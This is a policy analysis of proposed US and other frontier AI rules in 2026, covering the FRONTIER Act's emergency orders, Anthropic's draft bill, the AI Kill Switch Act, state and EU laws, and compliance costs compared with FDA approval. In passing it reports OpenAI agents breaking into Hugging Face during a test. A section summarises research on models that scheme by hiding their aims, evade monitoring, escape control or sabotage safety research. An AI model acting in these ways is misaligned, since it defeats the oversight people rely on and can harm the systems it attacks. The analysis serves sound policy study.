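Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on Alder on 1 March, after a preliminary determination that Alder-3 is dangerous. She normally has to give Alder notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if there is no time. The order takes effect at once. Alder has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and if it waits until then, the secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April, unless she has replaced it with a final one. A final order lasts 90 days, and she can renew it on a fresh finding. If she never decides on the hearing, she cannot issue a final order, and Alder-3 goes back on sale when the provisional order lapses.

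At the hearing, the secretary has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Rep. Trahan's office describes this as the burden of justifying the order, without mentioning the standard of proof. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", but federal contracting rules use the phrase for suspending companies suspected of misconduct. There it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". If courts gave it the same meaning here, Alder's own mixed pathogen results might be enough to support the order, and the government could win many unclear cases despite having the burden of proof.

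Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to prison. Alder could therefore lose its product for longer than Anthropic lost Fable 5 before any judge looked at the evidence, but it would know the government's reasons and when the order would expire.

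The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would have prevented the June controls only if officials had given such a risk as a substantial part of their reason. If they had said instead that a foreign competitor might copy the model, they could still have used export law. An administration that wanted to avoid the bill's procedure would presumably choose its stated reasons accordingly.

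### What has happened to the bill

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena reported that Obernolte said in September he hoped for a hearing in November, but none appears to have taken place by the end of that month.

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee from January, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so someone will have to reintroduce this one if it does not pass by early January.

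The bill will probably change. Trahan was rewriting it in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

The July text bars states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Somebody would then have to decide which state laws count as stricter. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this question but does not answer it.

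### Anthropic's draft and the judge

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, even if its own officials were already convinced of the danger. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Headlines about what the government could block, such as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* (2026), leave out the judge's role.

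The reported draft appears to set the same threshold of harm as the FRONTIER Act, which is more than 50 deaths or severe injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight.

Both proposals put the burden of proof on the government. While the evidence is in dispute, the FRONTIER Act takes the model offline and lets the developer argue afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until a judge rules, similar to a merger case but without the waiting period beforehand. A judge can act within hours in an emergency. But if the ordinary civil standard applied, mixed results like Alder's would not be enough, because Commerce would have to show that the danger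 was more likely real than not.

The draft would also replace licensed verifiers with registered evaluators. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and the evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) collects the objections. Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer wrote that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that studies AI law, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

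Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, because the wording was "not precise enough". That change would not address the objections about evaluators and judges. The company has an obvious interest in the judge's role, since the Commerce Department took two of its models offline in June without a judge's involvement. Its critics can reply that the next model to worry officials may really be dangerous.

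Like the executive order, the draft would not cover most companies. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy framework behind the draft would cover a developer of very large models only if it had more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

### The kill switch bill and the Senate

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a separate bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems. They would have to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, Homeland Security could order the company to slow the system down or shut it off, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).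 Companies that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but it probably wouldn't cover a repeat of that attack. The bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and only systems that the operator offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and used a model OpenAI had not released.

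The two House bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would bar the use of other laws to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk unless those laws expressly refer to the Act's emergency section. If Congress passed both bills as written, the FRONTIER Act could remove most of the power to halt models that the other bill would give Homeland Security.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have a rival draft in the Senate. Its effect will also depend on whether an official or a judge decides, what evidence is enough, and whether the model keeps running while the decision is pending.

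### Disclosure in the states, Europe and the White House accord

The state AI safety laws that the FRONTIER Act would override mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation but would have to prove the violation, and no state official can hold up a release.

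New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now works in much the same way. The version the legislature passed in 2025 went further by barring large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban. Illinois's SB 315 is similar. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists all three as targets of the federal bill.

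The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers that have signed the accompanying code of practice also send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time of release, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable.

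A developer does not need EU regulators to accept the report before the model goes on sale. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and to request that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

The White House accord of 29 September is at the other extreme, because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it. Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and called it "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but a company that broke its promises could still release any model.

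### Calls for approval before release

None of these measures makes every frontier developer wait for a decision before releasing a model. In August 2026, Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, called for approval before release. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made a similar call in the magazine *Entrepreneur* on 8 October.

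Congress could turn the FRONTIER Act into a premarket approval law by adding a rule that a very large developer may not release a new model until its verifier has judged the safeguards adequate. The bill already gives licensed verifiers access to a developer's records and a test to apply. The new rule would make the verifier a private approval authority, like a garage that certifies cars as roadworthy. It would also shift the burden of proof to the developer, because a verifier that could not tell whether Alder-3 was safe would have to withhold its approval, and Alder-3 would stay off the market.

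The change would give developers that pay their verifiers a much stronger reason to look for lenient ones. There might be only two or three licensed verifiers in the first years, and a backlog at any of them would hold up several companies. The bill would also need a new rule for disagreements, since it currently lets a developer release a model over its verifier's objection.

If the July text became law, states could not try premarket approval first. Among other things, it would forbid them to require certification "or other approval" as a condition of releasing a model, where the aim is to reduce catastrophic risk. Trahan's revised outline would let stricter state laws stand, so California might be able to adopt approval on its own.

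The table sorts each measure by what it actually contains. For proposals, it gives what the text or the reported draft would do.

| Measure | Who must prove what? | In what form? | Who may take part? | Who can stop a release, and on what showing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Nobody | Voluntary access for classified tests | Any developer | Nobody, under the order itself |
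| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 to 30 June 2026 | Anthropic, in practice, had to satisfy officials | Private talks | Any developer, but foreign nationals could not use the models | Commerce, with no published showing |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Verifiers must show independence and an adequate plan; Commerce must show adequate evidence of danger | Published framework and test results; verifiers' reports | Large developers that file a statement; licensed verifiers | Secretary of commerce, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
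| Anthropic's draft | Commerce must prove a foreseeable and imminent risk | Published framework and model reports; evaluators' reviews | Any developer; registered evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Operators must keep a working means of shutdown | Incident reports | Any developer | Homeland Security, after an incident |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The state must prove a violation | Published framework, model reports and incident reports | Any developer | Nobody; the state can seek fines |
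| EU duties on the most powerful general-purpose models | Developer must assess and reduce risks | Test records; for signatories of the code, a report arguing that the risks are acceptable | Any developer that notifies the Commission | The Commission, after release |
| White House accord | Nobody | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Companies that sign | Nobody |
| Approval before release, as Third Way and Hinton urge | Usually the developer, but the statute would have to say | For the statute to settle | Any developer that applies | The approving authority, before release |

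## What each arrangement costs and who pays

If Congress required approval before release, as Third Way and Hinton urge, developers would lose money in several ways, and waiting for the decision would cause only some of the losses. Separating these losses makes it easier to see which rule causes each one.

A company has to pay for evidence, including tests, expert opinions and security reviews. How much it needs depends on who has the burden of proof and how low the legislature sets the risk threshold. The company also has to turn the evidence into an argument and get someone to review it, and a required format such as a safety case adds to that work. If it needs approval before sale, it earns nothing from a finished model while it waits. A licence adds the cost of the security, staff and records that a company must have before it starts, and that cost is the same whether it then releases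 one model or ten. Someone also has to pay the authority's own costs.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose full evidence that Alder-4 is within the legal limit costs $40 million, writing the argument costs $2 million, and each day of waiting costs $1 million in lost sales. A licence costs a one-time $5 million. Alder can run its tests while its engineers finish the product, so testing causes no delay.

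If the law makes Alder prove that the model is safe but doesn't make it wait before release, Alder pays $42 million. If the law instead requires 30 days' notice and puts the burden of proof on the regulator, Alder does only the $10 million of testing it wants for its own purposes, then waits, and pays $40 million in total. If the law requires approval, and approval takes 180 days, Alder pays $222 million.

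| Arrangement (millions of dollars) | Evidence | Writing | Waiting | Entry | Total | Total with a limit ten times stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prove safety, no gate | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 312 |
| 30-day notice, burden on the regulator | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Approval after 180 days, burden on Alder | 40 | 2 | 180 | 0 | 222 | 492 |
| Licence for the company | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5, once | 5, once |

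The duty to prove safety and the 30-day notice cost almost the same, but for different reasons. Cheaper tests would help Alder a lot under the duty but very little under the notice, and a shorter waiting period would help only under the notice.

Approval costs Alder $182 million more than the notice, and $150 million of that comes from the longer wait. If the legislature kept the 180-day wait but put the burden of proof on the authority, Alder would pay $190 million. If it left the burden on Alder and cut the wait to 30 days, Alder would pay $72 million. A company seeking relief from this law should therefore ask for a faster decision before it asks for a lighter burden of proof.

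The ranking changes if the legislature tightens the limit from one failure in 10,000 uses to one in 100,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model meets the limit, a developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure instead of about 30,000. Suppose an expert has to check every trial by hand, at $1,000 each. Trials then rise from $30 million of the original $40 million to $300 million, which adds $270 million to both the first and third totals in the table. The notice still costs Alder $40 million, because Alder never had to show that it met the limit. The increase depends on the price of a trial. If a program could check each one for ten cents, the extra 270,000 trials would cost $27,000.

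The notice looks cheap partly because the table includes only Alder's costs. Alder skips $30 million of testing, so either the authority pays for that testing or nobody does it. If nobody does, the people the model might harm bear the risk. Waiting also affects customers, who go without the model, although some of Alder's lost sales will go to a rival.

These estimates also depend on the assumption that testing causes no delay. If the tests took four months and could start only once the model was finished, the duty without a gate would cost about $162 million and approval about $342 million. The burden of proof alone would then cause the company to lose months of sales, even if no official told it to wait.

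### What drug and device makers pay

The FDA publishes its fees and researchers have estimated the other costs, so we can compare the invented figures with real ones for medicines and medical devices.

The fees are small compared with the other costs. For the year to September 2027, FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists $28,653 for the shorter 510(k) route and $636,732 for full premarket approval. Most device businesses also pay $13,785 a year to register each site, which is the closest the system has to a licence fee. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists $4,600,753 for a new drug application that needs clinical data.

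Device makers wait a long time for FDA approval. MedTech Dive (2026) reported that, according to the brokerage BTIG, full approval took about 599 days on average in the first half of 2026, up from about 402 the year before. That average is not very reliable, because the FDA approved only 23 such devices and a few of them took exceptionally long. A 510(k) took about 156 days. MedTech Dive also reported that a draft agreement between the FDA and industry for 2028 to 2032 sets shorter goals of 285 days for full approval and 128 days, falling to 112, for a 510(k).

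Applicants cause some of the delay. According to *Turning Neural Prosthetics Into Viable Products*, each request for more information can "stop the clock" until the company answers, which adds weeks or months. An application with too little information lengthens the wait. In Alder's example the two costs simply add up, but in practice they make each other worse.

Estimates of the total cost of a device disagree, partly because they count different things. Makower, Meer and Denend surveyed 204 device companies for *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010). The companies spent an average of $31 million to bring a 510(k) device from concept to clearance, including $24 million on activities dependent on or related to the FDA. For full approval, the figures were $94 million and $75 million.

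That survey has serious weaknesses. Trade associations for device makers and venture capitalists supported it, and its lead author ran a device company and worked for a venture capital firm. FDAnews' *FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation* (2010) reports that only about 20 per cent of the companies contacted replied, and that an FDA spokesman said the low response might have biased the results. CenterWatch's *Editors* (2011) reports that a Democratic congressman asked editors of three medical journals to review studies of this kind, and that the editors found the studies unfit for a peer-reviewed journal. Researchers still use the numbers; for example, *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* repeats both totals without mentioning the criticism.

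The FDA spokesman also said the survey "compared apples to oranges" in setting American approval times against European ones, because companies come to the FDA earlier in a device's development. The survey's 54 months for full approval runs from a company's first conversation with the agency, so it includes years of clinical studies and not only time spent waiting for officials.

A later estimate covers only complex therapeutic devices that need full approval. Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues (2022), in *Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US*, put the average spending on a successful device at $54 million. This rose to $203 million when they included the cost of failed devices, and to $522 million when they also included the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. They relied on the opinions of nine experts for the early stages of development,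 which make up 85 per cent of the largest figure. Even the $54 million is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from $25 million to $200 million.

Preparing the application and getting it through FDA review made up 3 per cent of the $54 million and 0.5 per cent of the $522 million. These shares leave out most of the cost of waiting. The average review lasted 17.4 months, and at the 10.4 per cent yearly return that Sertkaya and colleagues assume, that delay adds about 16 per cent to every dollar already spent. In their table, they assign this extra cost to the earlier stages, when companies spent the money. By their method, an instant review would cut the $522 million by about $73 million, or 14 per cent. It would also bring the first sales forward by 17.4 months, which the estimate doesn't include.

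*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a new drug costs $173 million in direct spending, or $879 million including failures and the cost of capital. Human trials before approval accounted for 68 per cent of the direct spending, and the FDA application and review for 1.5 per cent. The paper reports that other published estimates range from $314 million to $4.46 billion, and that most earlier studies relied on totals supplied by manufacturers.

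| Route | FDA fee, year to September 2027 | Average time to a decision | Estimated development cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device, 510(k) | $28,653 | 156 days | Makower and colleagues: $31 million |
| Device, full approval | $636,732 | 599 days | Makower and colleagues: $94 million; Sertkaya and colleagues: $54 million, or $522 million with failures and capital |
| New drug with clinical data | $4,600,753 | 16.2 months | Sertkaya and colleagues: $173 million, or $879 million with failures and capital |

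The drug figures support Carpenter and Ezell's point that premarket approval costs companies more in experiments than in the regulator's decision. Drug companies would spend some of that money without a regulator, since they want to know whether their drugs work and have to convince doctors. Even so, most of the cost would remain if the regulator decided instantly.

Frontier AI may not follow the same pattern. Drug trials take years, while many tests of a model take weeks or months. A model also loses its value sooner than a drug, so a review as long as the FDA's recent average for complex devices could outlast the product. In Alder's example, waiting costs more than producing evidence whenever the review takes longer than 40 days. Evidence would become the larger cost again if the law set a very strict limit and each trial needed an expert.

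### The authority's budget

Reviewing evidence well requires staff. In the 2025 financial year, the FDA spent $410 million of company fees on reviewing devices, and fees and taxes together paid for the equivalent of 2,048 full-time staff. Companies sent in more than 21,000 submissions and may have received a decision or other response to each, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*.

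Regulators can charge companies with approved products as well as applicants. According to the Federal Register, application fees provide 20 per cent of the FDA's revenue from drug fees, and yearly fees of $416,857 per approved product provide the other 80 per cent. Established companies therefore pay most of the cost of reviewing new drugs, including their competitors'. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* gives a starting figure of about $1.5 billion from drug companies for the year, and $418 million from device companies.

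The FDA also charges small device companies a quarter of the normal application fee, and 51 per cent of companies that submitted a 510(k) in 2025 qualified as small. But the discount doesn't reduce the cost of evidence. A small company that seeks full approval saves about $478,000, less than 1 per cent of the $54 million that Sertkaya and colleagues estimate for a complex device.

An AI authority would have far fewer applicants to share its costs. If it employed 200 people at $300,000 each and reviewed six models a year, its $60 million budget would come to $10 million per model. That would be a large fee, but much less than the $180 million a developer would lose over a 180-day review if each day of waiting cost $1 million. Another 50 staff would cost $15 million a year, and if they cut every review by 30 days, they would save the six developers $180 million in total. Even developers that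 dislike mandatory review would therefore have good reason to want the authority well funded.

The FDA's recent experience is consistent with this. It cut more than 3,000 jobs in 2025, MedTech Dive reports, and its device reviews took longer in 2026. The cuts may not be the cause, since a few unusual cases pushed up the average for full approvals and the FDA cleared slightly more devices overall. The agency now wants to hire more than 2,000 people.

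### Evidence that nobody can buy in time

In Alder's example, a company that pays enough gets its evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025) that for the most dangerous systems, no company may be able to get the evidence, at any price, soon enough to matter. He defines a high-assurance safety case as one, open to audit, showing that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, such as humanity permanently losing control of its future. He suggests limiting that risk to 0.25 per cent over the company's lifetime.

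If a company builds AI within four years that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task people can do remotely, he puts the chance that the company will manage a high-assurance safety case at below 20 per cent.

One obstacle is that the company would have to protect the model's weights from theft by the most capable governments, even when those governments make it a top priority. Greenblatt doesn't expect any company to achieve this in four years without severely hampering its own work.

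The other is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and behaves well until it can act on them. Greenblatt thinks known methods will struggle to rule this out. If all the evidence came out favourably, which he considers about 15 per cent likely, he might lower his estimate of the chance of scheming to 3 per cent. The company would need further evidence to show that the risk was as low as 0.25 per cent. It might try to show that its monitoring would stop a scheming model, but he sees perhaps a 40 per cent chance that monitoring can't cut the risk even tenfold unless the company slows down so much that it can't compete.

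He also considers whether earlier AI systems could speed up the safety research. On optimistic assumptions, they might add the equivalent of six years of work. But five of those years would come from systems so capable that they would need high-assurance safety cases themselves, because a scheming model could sabotage the research.

This argument is mostly about how hard it is to gather the evidence and how strict the threshold is, and only partly an objection to safety cases as a format. Greenblatt thinks a case for a 5 per cent risk limit would be more achievable, though it would probably still need the same extreme security. He does point out that an argument outsiders can audit is harder to produce than evidence that would convince one expert who spent a long time on it. But a company could still write a structured argument that admitted a 5 per cent risk, and he thinks this would work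 much like an ordinary risk analysis.

A company that promised to pause until it had a high-assurance safety case might have to pause for years, and he doesn't expect any company to do that voluntarily and alone. He also wouldn't want a relatively responsible company to do it, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from less careful rivals. A law that stopped every developer would remove the competitive reason to carry on, but it would not produce the missing evidence any sooner, and in 2025 he thought governments were unlikely to act strongly enough in time.

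### Which cost an objection concerns

Most objections to "regulation" or "licensing" concern one or two of these costs, although critics usually present them as objections to the whole scheme. For each objection, the last column gives a change that would weaken it and keep the rest of the scheme.

| Objection | Cost it concerns | Change that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe | Evidence | A looser limit, or a narrower claim to prove |
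| People who write an argument for safety stop looking for danger | Writing and review | A second team that argues the opposite |
| Officials can't judge frontier models | Review, and the authority's budget | Higher pay, or outside experts |
| Developers will pay lenient evaluators | Review | An authority that chooses and pays the evaluators |
| Rivals will overtake a company while it waits | Waiting | A short deadline after which the product may go ahead |
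| Only rich companies can afford to comply | Entry and evidence | An exemption for small developers, or shared tests |
| Officials could punish a company they dislike | Entry, and any decision with discretion | Written criteria and an appeal to a judge |

Some real objections fit neatly into these rows. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* describes a worry much like Leveson's, that writing a safety case leads researchers to argue that a model is safe. That objection is to the format, and would apply even if the document cost nothing to produce and no official read it.

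Lorica (2026), a data scientist who is generally cautious about new regulation, raises several other concerns in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. He expects government agencies to struggle to hire people who understand the models, and he compares private evaluators with the credit rating agencies that took money from the banks they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. He worries about coordinated slowdowns because of competition, but he calls short delays to finish safety tests a reasonable compromise. His view of an approval requirement therefore depends on how long it delays a model, and a deadline would partly address his concern.

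In Alder's example, the licence costs $5 million and the evidence costs $40 million for each model. People who complain that only rich companies can comply tend to blame the licence, but a start-up excused from it would still face most of the cost. Letting the start-up reuse another company's published tests might help it more.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, made a similar mistake with the 2010 survey. It wrote that $24 million of the $31 million cost of a 510(k) device went "solely" on getting FDA approval. Makower and colleagues had counted all spending that depended on or related to the FDA, a much wider category. For devices that need full approval, roughly half of the total went on clinical studies and about a fifth on the approval itself. A faster decision would save little of the money spent on studies. The Mercatus Center also observes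 that quicker reviews have not brought more new products, as one would expect if evidence, rather than the wait, were the main expense.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced lets a developer release a model without waiting for anyone's decision. A senator who opposed it because a six-month wait would let Chinese rivals catch up with American companies would be making the same mistake. That would be a serious objection to approval before release, where the wait alone costs $180 million in Alder's example. The bill's routine costs are for audits, reports and verifiers, and an opponent would have to argue that those cost more than they are worth.
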